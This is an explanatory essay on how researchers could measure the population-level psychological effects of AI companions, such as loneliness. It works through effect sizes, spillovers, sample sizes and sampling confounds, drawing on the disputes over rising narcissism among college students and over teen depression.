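# How to measure the psychological effects of AI companions on a population: lessons from the disputes over generational change

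## AI companions, generational claims and the terms used to study them

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika gives each user a character to talk to, and Character.AI lets people design characters or chat with ones that others have made. Many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were not designed as companions. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a Stanford University report, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition that covers only chatbots designed to engage people emotionally. The wider definition is more useful for studying a whole population. A person who tells ChatGPT about their marriage every night is having much the same experience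 as a Replika user, but a count of companion app users would miss them.

AI companion products change quickly, which matters for anyone planning a five-year study around a single app. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2, the Character.AI Team (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, named a buyer that intends to keep the platform running. Existing users would keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s would not transfer. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which is due to hold its hearing on December 7 and 8.

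The main hope for AI companions is that they will relieve loneliness. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that most people want more social connection and that chatbots could help. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a pilot programme in New York in which older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), experiments have found that talking to a companion brings temporary relief, over periods of up to a week, apparently because people feel heard. Users also say that chatbots do not judge them and let them rehearse conversations they find hard to have with people. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and calls her AI companion Jack her husband, rejects the idea that users are fooling themselves. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said in Axios'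 *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026).

Critics fear that people will come to depend on companions and withdraw from each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to a companion, see less of others as a result, and grow lonelier. In the French experiment that Osmonbekov reports, adults who held personal conversations with a chatbot for four weeks enjoyed them but ended up lonelier than the control group. The concern extends to ordinary assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and met more people in person, although most of them had used the software mainly for productivity.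 Other allegations are much graver. In January 2026 Character.AI settled lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm after using the app. Such harm could occur while the average user's loneliness barely changed, so a study of averages alone could miss it.

The evidence on loneliness and dependence is mixed so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies that found harm, studies that found benefit and one that found no measurable effect. It also cites a survey of regular companion users, whose most common reasons for continuing were fun and curiosity. Many users are therefore not lonely people looking for a cure, and an effect found in lonely people may not apply to them. The question now concerns whole populations because use is so common, even among children. Nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have tried an AI chatbot or companion, according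 to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

### Two disputes about young people

Psychologists have already had two long arguments about whether a generation changed. The first was about narcissism, roughly an inflated sense of one's own importance. In 2008 Jean Twenge and her colleagues reported that US college students had become more narcissistic since the early 1980s. They used a cross-temporal meta-analysis, which relates average scores from published studies to the year the data were collected. The scores came from the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), a questionnaire in which people choose the statement that fits them better from each of 40 pairs. Kali Trzesniewski, Brent Donnellan and Richard Robins disputed the rise almost at once, using data from Californian students. Brent Roberts and his colleagues later found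 a slight decline since the 1990s, and Roberts concluded that there had never been an epidemic, as the Association for Psychological Science's *No Evidence for ‘Narcissism Epidemic’ Among College Students* recounts. *Egos deflating with the Great Recession*, by Twenge, Konrath and colleagues (2021), kept the original claim that scores rose until 2008 but reported that they fell afterwards. Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig, in *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?*, gathered studies from around the world up to 2023 and found that scores had, if anything, gone down over the whole period.

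The other continuing dispute is about depression in teenagers. In 2017 Twenge, again an early proponent, argued in a magazine article and a book, *iGen*, that depression among US teenagers had begun to climb in the early 2010s, as smartphones became common, and that the phones were a likely cause. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt brought the case to a much larger public in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), which focused on social media and used evidence from several countries. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed large surveys of adolescents and argued that the link between technology use and well-being was too small to support such a claim. The psychologist Candice Odgers objected that Haidt had mistaken a correlation for a cause, since troubled teenagers may simply use social media more. Other researchers have questioned whether some or all of the rise is real, because doctors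 and hospitals changed how they screen for and record depression.

People who study companions often have this second dispute in mind. Talayeh Aledavood, a researcher quoted in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, warns against embracing AI as unquestioningly as people embraced social media. But the clinicians Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) point out in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* that social media platforms connect teenagers with their peers, whereas a chatbot takes the place of a conversation partner. The findings on social media may therefore not transfer to companions, though the difficulties of measurement mostly do.

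### The basic terms

Questionnaire points have no natural size, so researchers usually express a change as a standardised difference, written d. They take the difference between two averages and divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose the average on a loneliness questionnaire is 40 in one year and 42 five years later, and the SD is 10. Then

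d = (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of people in the later year score above the earlier average, compared with 50% in the earlier year. Researchers can use d to compare results from questionnaires with different scales, but d also depends on how much the people sampled vary. Students at a single university vary less than the general public, so their SD might be 8, and the same two-point change would then give a d of 0.25.

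Researchers need data from more than one year to see a trend, and they commonly collect them in two ways. In a repeated cross-section, they put the same questions to a fresh sample each time. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit, surveyed 1,211 children and teenagers for its latest census of media use, five years after the previous one. It changed the age ranges in between, so anyone comparing the rounds has to check first that they are comparing children of the same ages. In a panel, researchers question the same people several times. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a panel that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months.

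A repeated cross-section surveys a new sample each time, while a panel follows the same people. If 30% of a country were lonely in both 2025 and 2027, a repeated cross-section would show that the share had not changed, but not whether the same people were lonely. A panel could show this. But its members grow older together and some drop out, and if the loneliest are the most likely to leave, loneliness in the panel will appear to fall even if nobody has become less lonely.

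A trend, or a gap between young and old, can have three sources. An age effect is due to how old people are. For example, 19-year-olds may be lonely because they have just left home, and they may get over it by 25, as earlier 19-year-olds did. A period effect is due to the year of measurement and affects people of all ages, as a pandemic does. A cohort effect is due to the year of birth. There would be one if children who grew up with AI companions found friendship harder for the rest of their lives and people born earlier did not.

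Age, generational and period effects are easily confused, as the narcissism dispute shows. Students score higher on the NPI than their grandparents do. This could reflect a difference between generations, but Roberts takes it as a sign that narcissism declines with age, and he suspects that older people have forgotten how self-centred they once were. Simply Psychology's *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span* notes that a comparison made in a single year cannot distinguish between these explanations. Following only one age group can also make a period effect look like a generational one. The 2008 claim rested on undergraduates alone, and the British Psychological Society pointed out that people of all ages might have become more narcissistic.

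Claims about causes also involve a distinction between two kinds of association. A between-person association is a difference between people who use companions more and people who use them less, while a within-person association is a difference in the same person at times when they use a companion more than usual. The two can run in opposite directions. Suppose Anna talks to a companion for 90 minutes on an average evening and has an average loneliness score of 50, while Ben talks for 10 minutes and scores 35. Across the two people, more use goes with more loneliness. But Anna scores 46 on evenings when she talks for two hours and 54 on evenings when she stops after one, so for her, more use goes with less loneliness.

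The Character.AI research that Stanford HAI describes is an example of a between-person association. Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao surveyed users of the app and found that, among those with small social networks, the intense users tended to report lower well-being. The companion may have made them unhappy, but it is just as possible that unhappy people with few friends talk to chatbots a lot, and the correlation alone cannot rule that out. A within-person association removes part of this problem because it compares Anna with herself, so her lasting traits cannot explain the difference. But a temporary event still could. For example, a quarrel with a friend could make her lonelier on Tuesday and also lead her to use the companion that evening.

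Neither association, then, is the same as an effect. The user effect is the average change that companion use causes in users, compared with how they would have been without it. The population effect is the change that companions cause in users and non-users together, either in the population's average or in the share of people above a cut-off, such as the threshold for probable depression. It includes non-users because of spillovers, the effects of one person's companion use on other people. If Anna stays in with her companion on Friday, the friend she used to see may be lonelier, even if that friend has never used a companion. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that spillovers do occur, because their participants spent more time with other people after giving up AI assistants, which presumably affected those people too.

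### Two questions

A study of how AI companions affect a population has to ask both whether the population has changed and whether companion use caused the change. The narcissism dispute was mostly about the first question. The depression dispute has been about both at once, which is one reason it is hard to follow.

To show that a population has changed, researchers need comparable samples and questions that keep their meaning. Questions keep their meaning, a property called measurement invariance, when people with the same level of a trait answer them the same way whatever their group or the year. Roberts and his colleagues had to adjust for a few items on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) that failed this test before they could compare decades. Survey questions that use the word "companion" may have a similar problem if people thought of a spouse or a dog in 2015 and think of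 an app now.

Showing that companion use caused a change takes a different kind of evidence. The cleanest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses a companion. When researchers cannot randomise, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control, such as a launch or a ban, that changes exposure for some people and not for comparable others. They often analyse it by difference-in-differences. If loneliness falls three points in the affected group and one point in the unaffected group over the same months, the estimated effect of the event is a fall of two points. Evidence about whole populations is still scarce. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, finds little support for general, population-level causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional harm, which it attributes partly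 to the technology being new.

Whether loneliness is rising and whether AI companions make people lonelier are separate questions. Loneliness could rise for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as higher rents or more work from home. It could also stay level while companions made people lonelier, if something else made them less lonely at the same time.

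## Defining a population effect and working out how large it could be

The claim that AI companions are making people lonelier is too vague to test until a researcher specifies what to measure, in which population, over what period and compared with what. For example, a researcher could define the effect as the difference between the average loneliness score of UK adults in 2028 and the average those adults would have had if nobody had used a companion since 2023. Nobody can observe the second average, so every study uses a substitute, such as the average from an earlier year or from a region where fewer people use companions.

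Epidemiologists often write out the randomised trial they would run if they could, then look for data that come close to it. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, lists what such a "target trial" must specify, including who is eligible, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. For AI companions, the choice of comparison can reverse the result. In the experiments that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews, a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In one study, however, texting daily with a companion relieved it less than texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer. The same app might therefore help someone who would otherwise have watched YouTube but harm someone who would otherwise have rung a friend.

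People also mix up effects on users with effects on a country. Haidt and Rausch criticize this in their chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), where they separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents from the question of whether its spread caused the rise in depression in the 2010s. Their example is Zuckerberg, who told the US Senate in 2024 that a National Academies report did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent mental health "at the population level". He could be right even if social media harms many of its users. For AI companions, the effect on users bears on whether the product is safe, and the population effect on whether it has changed the country.

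### Effects on people who never use a companion

Vaccines protect some people who never receive them, because a vaccinated neighbour is less likely to pass on the infection. Vaccine researchers have therefore had to define spillovers carefully, and Halloran's definitions also apply to companions. If two towns are alike except that 30% of people in Northtown use companions and nobody in Southtown does, the population effect is the difference in average loneliness between the towns. The spillover is the difference in average loneliness between Northtown's non-users and similar people in Southtown. Comparing the non-users with everyone in Southtown would be misleading, because Southtown also contains people who would have used companions if they could, and they may have been lonelier to begin with.

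No country is like Southtown any more, so a realistic study would compare lower use with higher use, say 10% with 30%. *Assessing Spillover Effects of Medications for Opioid Use Disorder* similarly compares different levels of treatment coverage in communities of people who inject drugs. A trial that randomises individuals would miss most spillovers, because its control group would also live among users, as people in Northtown do.

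Spillovers from social media appear to be large. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured what TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students in an experiment. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, users wanted to be paid $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, including themselves. Students without an account would have paid $67 for the others to quit. Haidt and Rausch argue that such group effects could be much larger than the effects found in trials of individuals, since teenagers who never opened an account also lost the company of friends who had. Another chapter of the same report, *Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (2026), found that internet use went from beneficial to harmful as social media became more common among a person's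 peers.

Companions may not work this way, since people aren't left out of social events for lacking a Replika account. More plausibly, companions affect other people by leaving users with less time or patience for them. In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), three people with close relationships to chatbots described avoiding social interaction, and a fourth said they had become less tolerant of real friends. These are a few users' own accounts, and we can't tell from them how the friends were affected. The effects on other people could also be good. For example, someone who has rehearsed a difficult conversation with a chatbot might then handle it better with their sister.

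### How far the average would move

Without spillovers, the population effect is the user effect multiplied by the share of people who are users. Suppose that 30% of a population use companions and that this makes them 0.20 SD lonelier on average. The population average then moves by

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD.

If the other 70% also became 0.03 SD lonelier because they saw less of their friends, that would add 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.021 SD and bring the total to about 0.08. This would make the population effect about a third larger, even though the spillover would be too small for any individual to notice.

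This kind of dilution also occurs in public health. *E4A Methods Note Effect Sizes* (Matthay, 2020) gives the example of laws that make children stay at school longer. An extra year of schooling reduces adult mortality by an effect size of about 0.03 and obesity by about 0.16. But most children would have stayed on anyway, so raising the legal minimum by a year adds only 0.1 years or less to average schooling. The law's effects are therefore about 0.003 on mortality and 0.016 on obesity.

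The share and the user effect have to refer to the same people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship or support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly. A researcher who finds an effect in weekly users should multiply it by about 8%, because using 33% would overstate the result about fourfold.

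The next step is to ask how many people a survey would need to detect the shift. If each of two survey waves questions n people, the standard error of the difference between their averages, roughly the typical size of its sampling error, is √(2/n) SD. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. As Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, explain, this requires an effect at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

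n = 2 × 2.8² / d².

For a d of 0.06, that is about 4,360 people per wave. The formula assumes a simple random sample, which few surveys have. For instance, pupils from the same school resemble each other, so each one adds less information than a pupil picked at random from the whole country. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a factor called the design effect. The table assumes a user effect of 0.20 SD, no spillovers and no users at the time of the first wave.

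| Share using companions at the second wave | Shift in the average | People needed per wave | With a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 30% | 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 8,700 |
| 10% | 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 78,400 |

Cutting the share of users by two-thirds makes the required sample nine times as large. A randomised trial that assigned one group to use companions and the other not to would need only about 390 people per group to detect the same user effect. Two simple random samples the size of Common Sense Media's census, 1,211 people each, could reliably detect a shift of 0.11 SD. If 30% of people were users, the user effect would have to be almost 0.4 SD to produce that shift.

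Even these figures are optimistic for a study that starts now, because many people already use companions. If use rose from 10% to 30% between the waves, the average would move by only 0.04 SD and each wave would need 9,800 people. The effect on users may also be smaller than 0.20 SD. Gelman and colleagues suggest taking the effect of a treatment when it works as intended, halving it because people respond differently, and halving it again on the assumption that half of them don't respond at all. If 0.20 SD were the effect under ideal conditions, the effect by this rule would be 0.05 SD among users and 0.015 SD in a population with 30% users. Detecting that population effect would take nearly 70,000 people per wave.

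### People above a cut-off

A small shift in the average can move many people across a clinical threshold. Suppose that 10% of a population score above a cut-off for severe loneliness, that scores follow a bell curve, and that users and non-users start out alike. If companions raise users' scores by 0.20 SD, the share of users above the cut-off rises from 10% to about 14%, while non-users stay at 10%. If 30% of the population use companions, the share of the whole population above the cut-off rises to about 11.2%. In a country of 50 million adults, that is an extra 600,000 people.

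This rise would be harder to detect than the shift in the average, because counting people above a cut-off ignores the differences among people on the same side of it. A survey would need more than 10,000 people per wave to detect an increase from 10% to 11.2%.

Haidt and Rausch use a similar calculation to argue that small effects of social media matter. They take a well-being scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. In trials, cutting down on social media improved well-being by about 0.22 SD. If all young adults improved by that much, the share below 41 would fall by roughly a third. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the average effect in short trials applies to everybody, including people close to the cut-off, who may respond quite differently from the typical volunteer.

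The average effect does not show who was affected. Gelman and colleagues describe a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. It may save 250 people in every 1,000 and do nothing for the rest, or it may save 350 and kill 100. Similarly, a population shift of 0.06 SD could come from 30% of people getting 0.20 SD lonelier or from a vulnerable 3% getting 2 SD lonelier. At a more severe cut-off, which only 1% of people exceeded beforehand, the first pattern would raise the share to 1.2% and the second to 2.1%. If companions helped as many people as they harmed, by the same amount, the average would not change at all. Researchers should therefore name in advance any groups they suspect are vulnerable and recruit enough people from each to estimate its effect separately.

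A survey is the wrong way to measure the rarest harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07%, or some 490,000 people. This figure gives an idea of the numbers involved, but it is not an estimate of harm, because many of these people would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT. At that rate, a survey of 4,360 people would contain about three such cases, and detecting even a doubling would take more than 33,000 people per wave. Surveys also rarely reach people in hospital and necessarily miss those who have died by suicide.

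Researchers can instead use case registers, which record diagnoses, hospital admissions or deaths across a whole area or health system. Halloran describes an Israeli study of the Covid-19 vaccine that used the records of an insurer with 4.7 million members. Its investigators matched 596,618 vaccinated people to unvaccinated ones and could compare even severe illness and deaths between the two groups. They knew who had been vaccinated, but a hospital record is unlikely to mention a patient's use of a chatbot. A similar study of AI companions would have to link patients' records to data on companion use, or compare places and periods in which use differed.

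### The smallest effect worth detecting

With a large enough sample, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so researchers need to decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter. Matthay defines the smallest important effect as the smallest one that would justify adopting a policy. That threshold depends on how much of a burden the policy imposes. A reminder that the user is talking to a machine imposes little burden and might be worth introducing for a tiny benefit, while a ban for under-18s would need a larger benefit to justify it.

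Psychologists often use the statistician Jacob Cohen's labels, which call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. As *Benchmarks* points out, these labels don't show whether an effect matters in practice. It mentions three alternatives: asking people how much change they notice, seeking a consensus among experts, and weighing costs against benefits. The first is hard to apply to a population effect, because an average shift of 0.06 SD may include some people whose lives changed and many who noticed nothing. Consensus seems feasible. When Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials to help them choose a smallest effect of interest, most were able to choose one.

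For companions, it may be easiest to start from the number of people above a cut-off. Suppose a health ministry decides to act if companions push an extra 1% of adults into severe loneliness. In the example above, that corresponds to a shift in the average of about 0.05 SD, which would take roughly 6,300 people per wave to detect. Setting the figure in advance also makes a negative result informative. If the plausible range for the change were −0.02 to 0.03 SD, the ministry could rule out a 0.05 SD shift. If the range were −0.02 to 0.10 SD, the study would have been too small to rule it out.

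Psychologists disagree about how low the threshold should be. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow argued in *Small Effects* (2022) that complex psychological outcomes have many causes, each probably with only a small effect, so a field that demands large effects will get inflated ones. One study estimated that Facebook's arrival at US colleges worsened students' mental health by 0.09 SD. Many scholars would call that trivial, but according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, the Happier Lives Institute argued that it could add up to substantial harm across millions or billions of young people.

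In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs and Pennington (2022) objected that anyone who calls a small effect important must provide evidence for this. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, including Orben and Przybylski, checked how other researchers were using the argument made by Götz and his co-authors. Of 48 papers citing it, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered why it might not matter. An effect can grow when it spreads from person to person, but it can also fade as people get used to its cause or return to their usual level of happiness.

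In a classic example from baseball, a player's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat, but about 75% of the variation in averages over 1,000 turns. The latest reply, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (Berggren and Flake, 2026), shows that the 75% figure depends on skill being the only lasting influence. If other lasting influences account for just 5% of the remaining variation in single turns, skill explains about 6% of the variation in averages over 1,000 turns. Berggren and Flake conclude that researchers who expect an effect to accumulate have to show that it does.

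Their objection is to the argument that effects accumulate over time, and it doesn't undermine the argument from scale. If nearly everyone used companions, non-users would hardly dilute the effect, so a lasting effect of 0.05 SD on users would be about 0.05 SD across the population, enough to meet the ministry's threshold. But a four-week trial cannot establish that the effect lasts, let alone that it grows to 0.5 SD over ten years.

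### Why a larger sample does not identify the cause

Suppose a survey with 100,000 people per wave finds that loneliness rose by 0.06 SD in two years. Sampling error is tiny with that many people, so the true rise is very probably between 0.05 and 0.07 SD. But AI companions might have caused a rise of 0.10 SD that something else partly offset, or no rise at all. Surveying a million people per wave would measure the total change more precisely, but it wouldn't help separate the effect of companions from other causes.

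Other influences can be as large as the effect the researcher is looking for. Life evaluations among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by nearly one point over the past decade, according to Particle.news' *World Happiness Report 2026 Finds Sharp Youth Decline*. If individual answers have an SD of about two points, that is a drift of about 0.05 SD a year, which would match the example's 0.06 SD effect in a little over a year. A researcher also could not safely subtract the drift measured in another country. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note in *World Happiness Report 2026* that in much of the rest of the world young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults', although social media is just as common there.

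## Keeping samples comparable across years: the dispute over rising narcissism

A researcher has to know that the earlier and later samples contain the same kinds of people before asking what caused a change of 0.06 SD. Psychologists studying narcissism argued about this for more than fifteen years, and much of the argument depended on whether students at the University of California, Davis, resemble students elsewhere.

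The 2008 paper that began the dispute drew on 85 samples totaling 16,475 US college students, tested between 1982 and 2006. Nobody had given the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) to a national sample every year, so Twenge and her four co-authors estimated the trend from studies that other psychologists had run for other reasons.

### How cross-temporal meta-analysis works

For their 2021 update, Twenge and colleagues searched for articles that cited the papers introducing the NPI, following the same rules as in 2008. They kept samples of undergraduates at four-year US colleges who had taken the 40-item version. They dropped groups chosen for being unusual, such as clients of a counselling centre, and samples that were more than 79% male or female. If an article left out the average score, they emailed its authors where they could. If they could not find the year of testing, they assumed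 it was two years before publication.

The result is a list of average scores, each with a year and a sample size. The researchers then fit a straight line through the averages, giving large samples more weight:

predicted average = a + b × year

Here b is the number of points by which the average changes each year. They read off the line's value for the first and last years and turn the gap into a standardised difference:

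d = (predicted average in last year − predicted average in first year) / SD among individuals

The SD is an average of the SDs within the original samples. In the 2021 update it was 6.86 points, so a d of 0.24 corresponds to about 1.6 points on the 40-point scale.

Dividing by the SD of the sample averages would make a modest change look enormous. Averages differ much less than individuals do, because high and low scorers within each sample cancel out. If the averages had an SD of 2 points, the same 1.6-point rise would come out as 0.8. Regression coefficients can be misread in a similar way. Twenge and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.92 for the link between year and average score at UC Davis between 2002 and 2008. This means that the yearly averages lay close to a rising line, but it doesn't measure how many points they rose.

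The method's main weakness is that it has to use whatever samples exist. A psychologist who needed participants in 1985 usually tested students at their own university, without trying to represent the country. Limiting the search to undergraduates keeps age and education roughly constant, but the colleges sampled can still change from decade to decade. Critics have also used simulations to question how accurately the method measures real change.

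### The low scores at UC Davis

Trzesniewski, Donnellan and Robins found no rise in narcissism when they compared students at three University of California campuses. Their data from 1979 to 1984 came from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, their 1996 sample came from Berkeley, and all their data from 2002 to 2007 came from Davis. Twenge and her collaborator Joshua Foster objected that campus and year had changed together, a problem known as confounding. Davis students scored lower on the NPI than students elsewhere, so the switch to Davis could have hidden a real increase.

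Twenge and Foster looked at Davis alone and found that scores rose between 2002 and 2007, by at least as much per year as in the 85 national samples. In *Narcissism in Gen Y* (2009), an exchange in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, Twenge's side found it strange that anyone called this a debate, since "our datasets and theirs actually show very similar results".

San Diego State University's *Narcissism Increasing Among College Students* (2009) publicised the Davis result as a study of more than 20,000 college students. A sample that large can show very precisely that scores rose at Davis, but no sample from Davis alone, however large, can show that they rose in the rest of the country.

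In 2010 Roberts and two colleagues combined the Californian data with the original 85 samples and again found no trend in narcissism. The Davis campus had supplied two-thirds of their data for the 2000s, according to Twenge and colleagues. After adjusting for campus, Twenge and Foster found a rise of 0.37 SD between 1982 and 2008.

A small example shows how the mix of campuses can have this much influence. Suppose students at Hill College average 17 on the NPI, students at Valley College average 15, and the SD among individuals is 7. In the 1980s most researchers who use the NPI work at Hill, but by the 2000s most work at Valley.

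| Period | Share of sample from Hill | Hill average | Valley average | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 80% | 17 | 15 | 16.6 |
| 2000s, if neither campus changes | 20% | 17 | 15 | 15.4 |
| 2000s, if both campuses rise by a point | 20% | 18 | 16 | 16.4 |

If neither campus's average score changes, the combined average still drops by 1.2 points, or 0.17 SD. If the average rises by one point at both campuses, the combined average still falls by 0.2 points, and a researcher who ignores campus will report no increase in narcissism.

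Wetzel, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic*, found that Davis students scored 0.29 SD lower on narcissism than students at the University of Illinois. If Davis students score that far below college students in general, raising Davis's share of the data from zero to two-thirds would lower the combined average by about 0.19 SD, even if narcissism stayed the same at every college. That would hide most of a real rise of 0.24 SD. This estimate is rough because it relies on one comparison school, but the objection about Davis was clearly serious.

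Adjusting for campus means giving each campus its own starting level in the regression, so that only changes within a campus count towards the trend. In the Hill and Valley example, this adjustment would recover the one-point rise. But a campus that appears in only one year contributes nothing to the estimated trend, because it has no earlier or later score for comparison. The adjusted result therefore depends on the few campuses where psychologists happened to give the NPI repeatedly, which are not a random sample either.

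Trzesniewski and Donnellan avoided college samples altogether in another paper from 2010. They analysed Monitoring the Future, an annual national survey of US high-school students, for the years 1976 to 2006, and found little meaningful change in most of the traits and attitudes they examined. This sample was far better than any in the NPI literature, since it covered the whole country every year and included teenagers who would never go to college. But the survey did not contain the NPI, so they had to rely on related questions. A published reply, *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* (2010), argued that the same answers supported the generational claims. It pointed to increases in materialism, self-satisfaction and high expectations, and to declines in trust and civic interest, and it attributed the few exceptions to problems with measurement and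 the labelling of variables. Even with the same national sample, the two sides disagreed about what the questions measured and how large a change had to be to count as meaningful.

### A decline measured from Berkeley

Wetzel's team, which included Roberts and Robins, used the NPI again to compare 1,166 students from the 1990s with 33,647 from the 2000s and 25,412 from the 2010s. After allowing for a few questions that had changed in meaning, they found that students scored 0.12 SD lower in the 2000s and 0.27 SD lower in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

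All the students from the 1990s attended Berkeley, where researchers had tested them in 1992 and 1996, and all the later ones attended Davis or Illinois. The comparison between decades was therefore also a comparison between universities, and the gap of 0.29 SD between Davis and Illinois was about as large as the decline itself. Much of the apparent decline could be the difference between Berkeley and Davis if Berkeley students score like those at Illinois, but not if they score like those at Davis. Wetzel and colleagues had no data from Berkeley and Davis in the same year, so they could not determine which was true, and they list the change of university among the study's limitations.

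They also analysed each campus separately, which avoids the problem. Scores at Davis fell between 2002 and 2015. Scores at Illinois did not change significantly between 2009 and 2012, but the Illinois samples were the smallest and gave the least precise results. These findings are more trustworthy than the comparison of decades, but they cannot show whether students in the 2000s were more or less narcissistic than students in the early 1990s.

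The mix of men and women also changed. Women score about 0.26 SD lower on average, and their share rose from 57% of the 1990s group to 69% of the 2010s group, which alone would lower the combined average by 0.03 SD. The effect is visible in the results, where scores fell by 0.24 SD among women and 0.17 SD among men, but by 0.27 SD in the two together. Some of the discrepancy may come from fitting a separate model to each group, but a combined change larger than the change in either sex is a good reason to check who was in the samples.

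Sampling from one campus doesn't keep the mix of students constant either. At Davis, the share of Asian students in the NPI samples rose from 37% in 2002 to 43% in 2007. An earlier analysis by Twenge and Foster had found that Asian Americans scored 0.30 SD lower than white students. If the extra Asian students had all replaced white ones, the average would have fallen by just under 0.02 SD. That is too little to matter for the narcissism dispute, but it would matter more in a search for a population effect of 0.06 SD.

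### A rise followed by a fall

Wetzel's team had described a continuous decline in narcissism that began before the recession of 2008. Twenge and colleagues disputed this pattern in their 2021 update. They set aside samples from Davis and the University of South Alabama for separate analysis, which left 164 national samples with 35,095 students. Scores in these samples rose by 0.24 SD between 1982 and 2008, then fell by 0.16 SD between 2009 and 2013.

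Scores at Davis followed the same pattern. The yearly averages, which Wetzel herself had supplied and which covered 58,287 students, rose from 2002 to 2008 and fell from 2009 to 2015. A change of campus cannot explain this, because all the data came from one campus. Dividing the data by decade had hidden the reversal, because Wetzel's 2000s group ran from 2002 to 2009, combining the years of rising scores with the start of the decline.

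The evidence from South Alabama is weaker. Scores there also fell after 2008, but the earlier rise was only marginally significant, and the earliest point is a 1994 sample of 119 students. Given the SD at that university, the 1994 average has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, or 0.18 SD, in either direction. Testing 14,200 students there between 2006 and 2016 did not reduce that uncertainty.

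Much of the disagreement up to this point was about the year in which the data ended. A 2009 press release presented the Davis data as proof of rising narcissism, and a 2017 paper used them as part of the case for a decline. The scores supported both descriptions because the first series stopped in 2007 and the second in 2015. The national data have the same problem. Twenge and colleagues report that about 19% of students chose the narcissistic answer to most of the NPI's items in 1982, about 30% in 2009, and about 19% in 2013. A comparison starting in 1982 would therefore show a large rise if it ended in 2009 but little or no change if it ended in 2013.

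Wetzel's team fitted curved trends to the three components of narcissism they measured (leadership, vanity and entitlement) and found that curves fitted better than straight lines. Twenge and colleagues are therefore not quite right to complain that Wetzel's paper contains no test for a curved trend. But Wetzel's team still summarised the results as a steady decline, and most readers would have come away with that impression.

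The cause of the fall is less certain than its shape. Twenge and colleagues suggest that the recession made young people humbler. In the national samples, scores were somewhat higher in years of low unemployment. At Davis and South Alabama, however, the links with youth employment were no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for year. The team also mentions Barack Obama's election and the spread of social media as possible causes. A single turning point around 2008 fits all three explanations, as well as any other change that happened at about the same time.

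### The largest set of studies

Oberleiter and colleagues published their much larger meta-analysis online in October 2024. It covered 1,105 studies and 546,225 people from 55 countries, tested between 1982 and 2023. Nearly all the trends were downward. Among students worldwide who took the 40-item version, the average fell by 0.072 points a year, or about 3 points over the whole period.

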